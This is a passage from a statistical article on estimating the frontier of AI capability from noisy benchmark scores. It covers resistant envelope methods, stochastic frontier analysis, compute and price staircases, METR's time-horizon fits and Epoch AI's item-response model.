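| Estimate from the ten systems | Qwen3-Max at its real 143.82 | At 157.77 | At 300 |
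|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 155.07 | 157.77 | 300 |
| Order-*m*, *m* = 5 | 152.7 | 154.9 | 213.2 |
| Order-α, α = 90% | 153.06 | 155.07 | 155.07 |

The order-*m* frontier reduces the damage from a wrong score but does not limit it. It is an average, so its breakdown point is 1/*n*, the same as the maximum's, and it resists outliers only when *m* is small compared with *n*. In a table of 200 systems with *m* = 25, the top score has a weight of 12%, and a false score of 300 would still raise the estimate by at least 17 points. The order-α frontier avoids this weakness because it depends on how many scores are above it, not how far above they are.

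The order-*m* and order-α frontiers have a statistical advantage over the full frontier. For fixed *m* or α, the estimation error shrinks at the ordinary rate *n*^(−1/2) however many inputs there are, and the ordinary bootstrap gives valid intervals. These intervals are for the order-*m* or order-α frontier, though, so an interval can locate the 90% quantile very accurately but give little information about the best system.

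The choice of *m* is partly arbitrary. Simar and Wilson write that analysts usually compute the frontier for several values, such as 25, 50 and 100, and find the share of observations above each one. This share falls as *m* rises, and analysts stop either at a chosen share, such as 5%, or where the share stops falling quickly. Observations still above the frontier at that point are possible errors worth checking. If AI systems of the same period have Gumbel scatter, doubling *m* raises their order-*m* frontier by 2.7 points, the same amount that doubling the number of releases raises the running maximum.

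### The *k*th-best score

The simplest resistant estimate is the second-best or third-best score so far. This is an order-α frontier in which α rises with the number of systems, *n*, to keep the rank fixed. Pushing the *k*th-best score arbitrarily high requires at least *k* wrong scores, so its upward breakdown point is *k*/*n*.

At the end of 2025, the best score in Epoch AI's full table was 155.07 and the second-best was 153.31. If the table had included a false score of 157.77 for Qwen3-Max, the second-best would have been 155.07. A false score of 300 would also have left the second-best at 155.07. As long as a single false score stays on top, the second-best score equals the true record.

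The drawback is that these methods estimate a lower frontier even when the data contain no errors. At the end of 2025, the second-best score was 1.76 points below the best, which is about six weeks of progress. The gap is largest just after a breakthrough. The second-best score did not reach o1's level until Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record, so an analyst who relied on it would have seen the biggest step in the worked series 104 days after o1's release.

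When several leaders are close together, the second-highest score may be a better estimate of the frontier than the highest. With four equally able leaders on the ECI, luck inflates the highest score by about 1.9 points on average but the second-highest by only 0.5. If one system is clearly ahead, the highest score is the better estimate, because the second-highest belongs to a weaker system.

Errors can also affect several scores at once. If OpenAI had accidentally trained both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which it launched together, on the test questions, the best and second-best scores would both have been wrong. A sensible precaution is to take each developer's best score and use the second-highest of these, although this usually puts the estimate further behind the frontier.

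### Frontiers that move

When time is the only input, order-*m* and order-α frontiers compare each date with every system released so far, and the older systems increasingly pull them down. Suppose scores rise steadily without scatter. The latest of *m* systems picked at random from a history of *T* years is on average *T*/(*m* + 1) years old. With *m* = 25, the order-*m* frontier is 28 days behind after two years and 56 days behind after four, so its slope is 4% too low. With α fixed at 95%, the lag is 5% of the whole history, or 73 days after four years. The *k*th-best score does not have this growing lag, because its rank stays fixed.

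Another way to avoid the drift is to use only recent systems. Tulkens and Vanden Eeckaut (1995) distinguished sequential frontiers, which use every observation so far, from contemporaneous frontiers, which use only observations from one period. The running maximum is sequential and assumes that nobody loses an ability. A contemporaneous frontier can fall even when nobody has. In the two months after Claude Fable 5 came out, 20 systems were released and none beat it, so a frontier for those two months alone would have dropped, although developers had lost no abilities.

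A false score damages a contemporaneous frontier for only one period. If an analyst had divided the worked series into quarters, the false Qwen3-Max score would have raised the frontier for the third quarter of 2025 from 150.00 to 157.77, but the fourth-quarter frontier would have been correct at 155.07. The apparent fall of 2.7 points would also have suggested an error in the third quarter, a sign that a sequential frontier cannot provide because it never falls. The disadvantage is that each quarter has only about 18 systems, so a quarter without a major release looks like a setback.

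A moving envelope can also produce forecasts. In 2006, Inman, Anderson and Harmon tested this on American jet fighters introduced between 1944 and 1982. Their method measures how quickly new aircraft push older ones below the frontier, and uses that rate to predict when an aircraft with given specifications should first fly. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of a regression that Joseph Martino had fitted to fighter data. This is encouraging, but there were few aircraft to forecast, and engineers know an aircraft's speed or range far more exactly than testers know an AI system's ability.

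### The cheapest way to reach a given score

Analysts can also draw an envelope along the bottom of the data. In December 2025, one analyst estimated how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability was falling. The analyst combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for systems from 2023 to 2025. At each of 13 score levels, from 5 to 65 points, the analyst kept only the systems that reached the level with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. In economists' terms, this envelope is a free disposal hull with two inputs, date and compute.

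The average slope, using the analyst's own weights for the 13 levels, was a 57-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a fall of about 3-fold a year for 2012 to 2023, counting only pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training. The newer estimate measures catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can match an existing ability with less compute, not how fast better algorithms improve the best systems. Catch-up may well be faster, because developers can train small systems on the output of large ones.

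The slopes for individual levels varied from 2-fold a year at 50 points to 30,000-fold at 45. When the analyst included less certain compute estimates, the figure for 50 points became 26 quadrillion-fold. One critic argued from this spread that the method was unreliable, and blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Developers had trained both with enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and when the first system to reach a level is wasteful, the later fall in compute looks steeper. Grok 3 was the first to reach 45 points, for example, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, too soon for better algorithms to explain the difference.

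The analyst reran the calculation without the two systems. The average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two systems did not drive the result, but pointed out that the fall in the average was still large, given that Grok 3 alone probably caused it.

Errors in compute estimates bias the staircase downward, just as errors bias a running maximum upward. An estimate that is too low puts a system on the staircase, while one that is too high usually removes it. An early version of the analysis gave figures as high as 200-fold because Epoch's database had wrong compute estimates for a few small systems. When the analyst left out one system at a time, the slope stayed between 14-fold and 26-fold at 30 points, where five systems formed the staircase, but ranged from 1.2-fold to about ten-million-fold at 10 points, where only three did. A staircase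 of the second-lowest compute would have protected against any single bad estimate, and the lower levels had enough data for it, since 31 systems had reached 30 points.

Other problems affect every system in the same direction, and a resistant envelope would not remove them. Later systems are more likely to have trained on material resembling the benchmarks. Reasoning systems also use a lot of compute when they answer, which the estimate leaves out. The critic thought these problems made the result too high, but agreed that 3-fold was too low. For the year to September 2026, the critic's forecast implied a fall of about 13-fold. The analyst forecast 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. That interval summarizes the evidence much better than the figure of 57. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used nearly the same method in an appendix and found falls between 2-fold and 400-fold,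 with a median of about 10-fold. Its researchers considered the method quite unreliable.

Prices are easier to measure than compute because companies publish them. The same analyst found that the lowest price per token (the unit of text companies charge for) for a given score fell by a median of 37-fold a year and a weighted average of 82-fold. But newer systems often use many more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for this in 2025 and found that the price of achieving a given level of benchmark performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After comparing only open systems and allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed about 3-fold of that to better algorithms.

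## Stochastic frontier analysis: separating noise from shortfall

Envelope methods treat every gap below the boundary as shortfall, so a lucky score pushes the boundary up. In 1977, Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt, and separately Meeusen and van den Broeck, proposed stochastic frontier analysis, which allows for both luck and shortfall. It uses all the scores, including those far below the record, and the fitted frontier can run below a score that was probably lucky.

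### The composed-error model

For system *i*, released on date *tᵢ*, the model is

*yᵢ* = *m*(*tᵢ*) + *vᵢ* − *uᵢ*.

Here *m*(*t*) is the frontier, usually a simple formula such as a straight line, *v* is noise, and *u* is the shortfall, which is never negative. In the standard version, *v* is normal with standard deviation σᵥ, and *u* is half-normal, meaning the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σᵤ. This makes small shortfalls the most common, and the average shortfall is 0.80σᵤ. Strictly, *m*(*t*) is the ceiling, as in envelope methods. The gap between the ceiling and the best system is small if many systems come close to the ceiling. If σᵤ is 2 points, the best of ten systems is on average about a quarter of a point below it.

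Let ε = *y* − *m*(*t*) be a score's distance above the frontier, σ² = σᵤ² + σᵥ², and λ = σᵤ/σᵥ. The density of ε is

*f*(ε) = (2/σ) φ(ε/σ) Φ(−λε/σ),

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The φ part is a bell curve. The Φ part is close to 1 for scores far below the frontier and close to 0 for scores far above it, so it trims the curve's upper side. The analyst adds up ln *f*(ε) over all systems and picks the line, σᵤ and σᵥ that make the total as large as possible.

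The fitted model also divides each system's ε into luck and shortfall. Suppose σᵤ and σᵥ are both 1.8 points and a system scores 2 points above the frontier. Its expected shortfall is 0.7 points, so its expected luck is 2.7 points.

### How skewness tells the two apart

Noise and shortfall both scatter the scores, but noise is symmetric and shortfall only pulls them down. The residuals (each score minus its fitted value) should therefore have a longer lower tail. The average cubed residual, or third moment, measures this skewness. Noise contributes nothing to it, and half-normal shortfall contributes −0.218σᵤ³.

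A simple way to fit the model without maximising the likelihood is to fit an ordinary least-squares line and estimate σᵤ from the third moment of the residuals. Subtracting the variance of the shortfall, 0.363σᵤ², from the residual variance gives σᵥ², and raising the line by 0.80σᵤ gives the frontier.

A σᵤ of 9.5 roughly matches how far the systems released in the first half of 2026 lay below the record on the ECI. With a noise standard deviation of 1.8 points, the residuals would have a variance of about 36 and a third moment of about −187, and the frontier would lie 7.6 points above the average line.

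Now suppose such a table has 122 systems and one of them is Qwen3-Max with the false score of 157.77. If the slope stays fixed, the estimated frontier moves down by only about 0.1 points, whereas the running maximum jumped by 7.8. But a score more than about 22 points above the frontier would reverse the skewness, and the method would then estimate no shortfall. A false score of 300 would therefore lower the frontier by about 6 points. A score wrongly recorded as zero, which a running maximum would ignore, would raise the frontier by 29 points. The likelihood version is also sensitive to outliers, which the 1977 paper by Aigner and colleagues already noted, according to *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (2024).

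### When the shortfall disappears

In a small sample, the skewness of the residuals can easily have the wrong sign by chance. Waldman proved in 1982 that, for a straight-line frontier, the likelihood estimate of σᵤ is then zero. The frontier becomes the ordinary least-squares line through the middle of the data, and the model attributes every gap below it to noise.

Simar and Wilson (2005), in *Estimation and Inference in Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models*, measured how often this happens when the model is exactly right. They drew 1,000 samples for each combination of sample size and variance ratio σᵤ²/σᵥ². The table shows the share of samples with the wrong sign.

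| Observations | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 46.4% | 39.0% | 32.0% | 11.4% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 45.5% | 38.1% | 21.9% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 40.5% | 30.1% | 14.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 37.2% | 22.8% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 22.0% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even when σᵤ/σᵥ is 1, the variance of the shortfall is only about a third of the variance of the noise, because a half-normal shortfall has variance 0.363σᵤ².

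In the worked series, the sign of the skewness depends on a single record. The skewness of the 13 residuals is −0.06, which puts the frontier 0.6 points above the average line. Without GPT-5 Pro, which only just beat GPT-5, the skewness is +0.44 and the estimated shortfall is zero. Records are also the wrong data for this model, because a system far below the frontier cannot set a record.

Wrong skewness is also common in real data. Papadopoulos and Parmeter (2023), in *The wrong skewness problem in stochastic frontier analysis*, cite a 1992 study that found it in 27% of 1,318 industry samples from five countries. A 2007 survey found it in none of 117 published applications. Papadopoulos and Parmeter conclude that researchers usually abandon such samples, so the published studies overstate how well the method works.

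Simar and Wilson argue that the wrong sign is not evidence against the model and that the researcher should collect more data. Papadopoulos and Parmeter reply that the shortfall may be skewed the other way, with most firms far behind and a few near the frontier. They add that if luck produces the wrong sign 20% of the time, the sign is right the other 80%. Those percentages describe samples in general. Once the wrong sign has appeared, the probability that luck caused it also depends on how plausible this reversed skew was beforehand, so the researcher needs some knowledge of the industry. Papadopoulos and Parmeter do recommend thinking this through before changing the model.

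Their own simulations suggest that the noise is usually responsible. With 1,000 observations and a ratio of 0.5, the noise was skewed upwards in 94% of the samples with the wrong sign. Several fixes force the shortfall to be positive, for example by putting a lower bound on the skewness. The estimate then ends up at the bound, so it depends largely on how the bound is chosen. *Mixed Frequency Stochastic Frontier Model* (2026) lists attempts to solve the problem, some published as recently as 2025.

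### Coverage

Simar and Wilson also tested the intervals that researchers usually report for average efficiency, which is output as a share of what the frontier allows. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value in 1,024 simulated datasets.

| Interval | Observations | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100 | 54.4% | 64.9% | 81.7% | 99.6% |
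| Bootstrap | 100 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| Usual | 1,000 | 74.5% | 95.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Bootstrap | 1,000 | 98.1% | 96.9% | 94.5% | 94.2% |

The usual interval for average efficiency describes how much efficiency varies between firms, not how uncertain the average is. This is like using the range of people's heights as a confidence interval for their average height. The interval is far too wide when the shortfall is easy to detect. When σᵤ is estimated at zero, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100% efficiency, so it always misses a true average below 100%.

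For the bootstrap, Simar and Wilson fitted the model, simulated 2,000 datasets from it with fresh noise and shortfalls, refitted the model to each one, and took quantiles of the results. This captures the uncertainty about σᵤ even when the original estimate is zero, because about half of the simulated datasets then give positive estimates. *Inferences from Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models* (Simar and Wilson, 2010) recommends constructing intervals for individual firms by bagging, which averages predictions over many resamples.

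People tracking AI care more about the height of the frontier. In the 2005 simulations, the usual interval for the intercept of the frontier line had about 95% coverage. This is not very reassuring, because the intercept lay far outside the data, where uncertainty about the slope is much larger than any error in the height. Coverage can be much worse in the middle of the data. With 100 systems and σᵤ and σᵥ both equal to 1.8 points, the estimated frontier collapses to the average line in 30% of samples. That line is 1.4 points too low and has a standard error of only 0.2, so an interval around it almost always misses the true frontier, and overall coverage cannot be much above 70%.

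Researchers often test for shortfall by comparing the estimate with its standard error. With 100 observations and no true shortfall, one common version of this test found a shortfall in 21% of samples instead of the intended 5%. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without shortfall, found one in 6%. But it detected a real shortfall in only 14% of samples at a ratio of 1, and in 89% at a ratio of 10. Finding no significant shortfall among a few dozen similar systems is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

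### Frontiers without a fixed shape

When a straight line is the wrong shape for the trend, a two-stage method called StoNED can replace it with the best-fitting curve that always rises and never steepens. The method then uses the skewness of the residuals to estimate how far to lift the curve. The assumed distribution of shortfall affects the curve's height but not its shape. An analyst tracking AI would have to drop the condition that the curve never steepens, which is the convexity assumption from data envelopment analysis. The method also assumes that the spread of shortfalls stays constant, so the curve rises too slowly if the typical release falls further behind over time.

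Hall and Simar, in *Estimating a Changepoint, Boundary or Frontier in the Presence of Observation Error*, drop the half-normal assumption as well. Without noise, the density of scores would fall abruptly to zero at the frontier. Noise turns this cliff into a slope, and they estimate the frontier as the point where the slope is steepest. If the density of true abilities is flat just below the frontier, θ, the steepest point is exactly at θ. Otherwise, for small normal noise, it is at about

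θ + σᵥ² *f*′(θ)/*f*(θ),

where *f* is the density of true abilities and *f*′ is its slope just below θ. The bias is proportional to the noise variance, not to its standard deviation, so halving the noise cuts the bias by three quarters. If shortfalls follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 7.6 points, noise of 1.8 points makes the estimate 0.43 points too high, and noise of 0.9 points only 0.11. By comparison, the luck of the top score among equally good systems falls only by half when the noise halves. A further correction reduces the bias to the order of σᵥ³.

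Finding the steepest point takes a lot of data because, with a fixed amount of noise, the random error shrinks only as *n*^(−2/9). Halving it takes about 23 times as many systems. Epoch AI's table has too few releases to locate a steepest point separately for each quarter.

Statisticians have also tried to remove the noise entirely, a process called deconvolution. *Assignment at the Frontier* (2025) cites a 2004 result that if the noise is normal, the best possible error shrinks only with the logarithm of the sample size, even when the noise variance is known. This happens because normal noise smooths a sharp edge so thoroughly that many different edges produce nearly the same scores.

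Kneip, Simar and Van Keilegom (2012; final version 2015), in *Boundary estimation in the presence of measurement error with unknown variance*, estimate the frontier and the noise variance together. They approximate the distribution of true output with a histogram and penalise jagged histograms. With *n* systems, the error in the frontier then shrinks as (ln *n*)^(−3/2), so going from 220 systems to 48,400 would cut it only to about 35% of its original size.

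Their method does better on moderate samples than this rate suggests. In a simulation with 100 firms and noise a fifth as large as the spread of shortfalls, its squared error was about 30% to 50% of Hall and Simar's. However, it requires a stricter assumption about the noise.

| Method | Noise | Shortfall | Frontier over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Normal, variance estimated | Half-normal | Chosen formula |
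| StoNED | Symmetric, constant variance | Usually half-normal | Rising, never steepening |
| Hall and Simar | Small, most likely value zero | Any shape with a jump at zero | Smooth |
| Kneip and colleagues | Exactly normal, variance estimated | Any smooth shape with a jump at zero | Smooth |

### Using known score errors

Economists usually have to estimate the noise variance from the same data as the shortfall. AI testers can measure much of the noise variance separately, by resampling questions and repeating attempts. For example, *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found a typical standard error of 0.8 points this way and propagated this uncertainty to a frontier of score against energy use. Of the 21 configurations on the frontier, 18 stayed there in at least 85% of the resamples. This measures how stable the frontier's membership is, but it does not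 remove the noise already in the scores.

In the composed-error model, the analyst can fix σᵥ at its known value for each system and estimate only σᵤ and the trend. Any residual variance that the noise does not explain is then attributed to shortfall, so skewness is no longer needed to separate the two. *Regulation and Frontier Housing Supply* (2022) does something similar with apartment prices. It estimates one part of the noise from differences between apartments in the same building and another from differences between buildings in the same block, and treats the rest as deviation from the frontier.

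Knowing the noise helps a lot when the shortfall is small. With a variance ratio of 1, the estimated shortfall is zero in 39% of samples of 25 systems when the noise is unknown and in about 18% when it is known. With 100 systems, knowing the noise reduces the share from 30% to about 2%.

The worked series also shows how the method can fail. Epoch AI's intervals imply an average noise variance of about 2.0, but the 13 records scatter around their line with a variance of only 1.3, which leaves no variance to attribute to shortfall. Selecting only records reduces the scatter, and errors that the systems share do not show up as scatter. An analyst should therefore fit the model to all releases and account for shared errors.

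Even if the analyst knows the noise exactly, the estimated frontier depends on the distribution assumed for the shortfalls, because the analyst must convert their spread into an average. Suppose the shortfalls have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Their average is 7.6 points if they are half-normal, 5.7 if they are exponential, and 9.9 if they are spread evenly from zero to a maximum. The estimated frontier shifts by the same amount as the average, so the choice of distribution can move it by more than four points, or about three and a half months of progress.

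### Small systems fall short by design

A bakery that makes too few loaves is probably inefficient, but GPT-5 nano scores below GPT-5 because OpenAI built it to be small and cheap. A table of all releases therefore mixes small gaps between rival flagships with large, deliberate gaps for small systems, and a half-normal curve cannot describe both.

In an invented example, the flagships have half-normal shortfalls with σᵤ = 2, the small systems lie around 12 points below the frontier with a standard deviation of 3, and the noise is 1.8 points. The table shows how far the estimated frontier is from the true one in a very large sample.

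| Share of small systems | Estimate from skewness | Estimate from known score errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 points too high | 2.3 points too high |
| 50% | 1.6 points too low | 0.7 points too high |
| 80% | 9.9 points too low | 3.3 points too low |

When most systems are small, the few flagships form an upper tail. The skewness then has the wrong sign, for the reason Papadopoulos and Parmeter gave, and more data would not correct it. Knowing the score errors helps, but the estimated frontier still depends on which releases the table includes. If the share of small systems rose from 20% to 80% over the period, the estimated frontier would lose 5.6 points relative to the true one, or nearly five months of progress.

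Analysts could fit the model only to flagships, but they would need a rule for identifying them that does not depend on the scores. Restricting the sample would also leave perhaps 25 similar systems with a variance ratio near 1, and in such samples the skewness has the wrong sign about 39% of the time. Known score errors matter most in this case. Analysts could instead add price or training compute to *m*, so that the model compares systems of similar price or compute. A third option is a mixture model, such as one from 2013 in which some firms have no shortfall and the rest have a half-normal shortfall. That model can also collapse when the skewness has the wrong sign, and each extra parameter makes the estimates less precise in a sample this small.

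No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted the composed-error model to AI systems. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an economic framework for evaluating language models, cites the 1977 paper by Aigner and colleagues. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects a quality-cost frontier for two opposing biases, but does not use the composed-error model to separate noise from shortfall.

The closest application is *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which compares the price and quality of 318 language models using data envelopment analysis, a method with no noise term. Only two models are on the frontier, both from the company Liquid and priced at $0.01 per million tokens. The average efficiency is 0.087, and Anthropic's is 0.04. The version used assumes constant returns, so a system that costs 100 times as much must be 100 times as good to count as equally efficient. Benchmark scores cannot rise that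 much, so the cheapest systems almost automatically rank as the most efficient. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes the low figures for closed-source companies to their high prices, not to inferior technology.

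## Scoring each AI system with its error before taking the maximum

Stochastic frontier analysis works much better when the analyst already knows how noisy each score is. METR and Epoch AI both publish an interval with every score, so an analyst can start from those. METR fits each system separately, while Epoch AI fits all its systems and benchmarks together, which makes it possible to calculate how uncertain the highest ability is, whichever system has it.

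### How METR computes a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR's current set has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. Each AI system attempts each task six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

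METR then assumes that a system solves a task of length *t* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, this is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that maximise

Σ *w* [*S* ln *p* + (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *p*)],

where the sum runs over tasks, *S* is the share of attempts the system passed, and *w* is 1 divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single task, not 16 times.

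The same curve gives the horizon for any success rate *q* as *h*(1/*q* − 1)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. This curve is shallow, with a success rate of 56% on 8-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. If the true rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, the 50% horizon would be about 24 hours.

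Because the fitted curve has only two parameters, its horizons are also linked. METR pointed out in January 2026 that a system's 80% horizon can fall when the system gets better at the long tasks it rarely solves, because the curve becomes flatter. METR would prefer a flexible curve that never rises as tasks get longer, but had wanted an easily understood method.

METR computes the interval with a bootstrap that draws task families first, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task. Starting with families matters because an AI system tends to pass or fail similar tasks together. Repeated attempts at one task are also far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it more often on the same tasks would have added little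 information.

The resulting interval includes uncertainty from chance in the attempts and in the choice of tasks, but not from errors in the assumed shape of the curve or in the human times.

### What moves the highest horizon

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest horizon in March 2026, so METR used it to test how much the other choices matter.

The first problem was the penalty term that METR removed on 3 March. METR had multiplied the log-likelihood by 10 and subtracted β², which pulled every slope towards zero. The many short tasks hold the left end of a strong system's curve in place, so a flatter curve crosses 50% further to the right. For weak systems, the penalty moved the crossing to the left. METR has since raised the multiplier to 100,000, so the penalty has no practical effect.

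Failures on very easy tasks also have too much influence. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on a one-minute task, so a few failures there make the whole curve shallower. When METR refitted Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this was a strictly better record.

METR also tried curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, curves that use a different formula, and curves with no fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information.

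The choice of tasks mattered even more. When METR left out the public tasks, the result dropped by almost five hours, and almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its attempts, while the previous version, Opus 4.5, had passed between 0% and 50%.

Errors in the human times push the top horizons up. Suppose true task lengths are centred on one hour with a standard deviation of three doublings, and the estimates have an error of about one and a half doublings, as METR found for expert guesses. A task listed at 16 hours then has an expected length of about 9 hours, because an extreme estimate is probably partly due to error. A system that solves half of the tasks listed at 16 hours is therefore solving half of a set of tasks that take about 9 hours.

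METR used SIMEX to estimate the size of this effect. It added extra random error to the task lengths, refitted the curve on 200 simulated datasets for each amount of error, and measured how fast the horizon grew. It then extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, depending on the version of the calculation. Extrapolating from more noise to less is risky, and in the simulations the same amount of added error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A simpler check, which capped every task at 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

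The table combines these changes for Opus 4.6. Some of the uncorrected values are worked back from METR's percentages.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, length errors removed | Private tasks | Private tasks, length errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 h | 7.6 h | 7.2 h | 5.3 h |
| Logistic with 0.5% unavoidable failures | 11.2 h | 7.1 h | 7.0 h | 5.2 h |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 h | 7.9 h | 5.8 h | 5.6 h |
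| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 h | 6.8 h | 7.5 h | 5.2 h |

METR concluded that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate within the published interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. Each change alone does so, but together they take the estimate to the bottom of the interval and, in two cases, just below it. The four curves agree much better after the correction for length errors, so those errors may cause much of the disagreement.

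Other evidence suggests that 12 hours was too low. The human times leave out people who failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler counted the failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%. Cotra also noted that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, four of them reliably, and that AI agents had completed some well-specified projects that would take people weeks. It is hard to say whether 12 hours was too high or too low, and the published interval covers only part of the uncertainty.

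Random errors in the human times widened ErnestScribbler's intervals only slightly, because they mostly average out across tasks. But a bias could distort the doubling time if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look too short, the newest systems would get horizons that are too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

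### The edge of the task set

For a system with a one-hour horizon, METR has many shorter tasks, which the system mostly passes, and many longer ones, which it mostly fails, so the point where success crosses 50% is well measured. A new leading system passes nearly all tasks up to several hours long, and METR has few tasks long enough to show where it starts to fail. The estimate of its horizon then depends on how the fitted curve extends past the data. Since records come from the most capable systems, the horizons that matter most for the frontier are usually the least well measured.

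In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that had decided that year's top horizons. Their topics were public, so a developer could have trained for them, perhaps by accident. A commenter replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of data, not on those few tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, which made the intervals for recent systems significantly narrower. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours.

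Four months later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This interval is proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the newest system does not always have the widest interval. But both upper ends lie far beyond the longest task and have hardly any data to support them, so METR gave a lower limit instead of a single estimate. Plotting a point at exactly 16 hours would treat that limit as an estimate and flatten the trend line.

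Timothy Lee warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Kinniment and colleagues' November update extended its range with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week.

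The update also included tasks that a program cannot check. METR asked systems to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks can reduce extrapolation error, but open-ended tasks like these add another source of error because human graders may disagree.

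### Does human time measure difficulty for AI?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by replacing human time with a flexible function *f* of it:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*).

Each system has its own ability α, while β and *f* are the same for all. The function *f* can rise at any rate but can never fall. The fitted function is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a small gain in ability can raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. A small error in measuring ability, such as one caused by luck on the tests, can have the same effect.

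Their fuller model gives each task its own difficulty, because tasks of the same length vary and tasks in one family resemble each other. It also allows repeated attempts at a task to be correlated. In the data, 83% of the sets of attempts are all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent, as METR's likelihood assumes.

To test both versions, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both versions beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these systems' estimates moved outside METR's original 95% intervals, which is clear evidence that those intervals leave out a source of error. For the strongest systems, all the methods gave nearly the same curves, so the new estimates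 change the early part of METR's chart much more than the current frontier.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with the abilities α from their fuller model. After rescaling, the two matched almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than METR's horizons matched Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability with a somewhat misleading scale of minutes and hours. The same problem could return for tasks longer than 30 hours, because their difficulty may not follow a straight line. If difficulty levels off there, horizons will rise sharply without much progress in ability.

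Moss (2026) made a stronger criticism in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, arguing that METR overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten because it ignores how much difficulty varies among tasks of equal length. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success on a typical task of some length, but difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. Hard tasks then lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it, and the average falls to about 70%. The 50% horizon is unaffected because the two effects cancel there. However, METR fits its curve to results pooled over easy and hard tasks, so the variation already makes the curve shallower. METR's own alternative curves also raised the 80% horizons, so a tenfold error seems unlikely.

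### How the ECI links different tests

Most benchmarks have no human times, and few systems have taken all of them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test (*AI Measurement Science*), solves this by estimating the difficulties too. Epoch AI predicts the score of a system with ability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope α as

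score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

A system whose ability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%.

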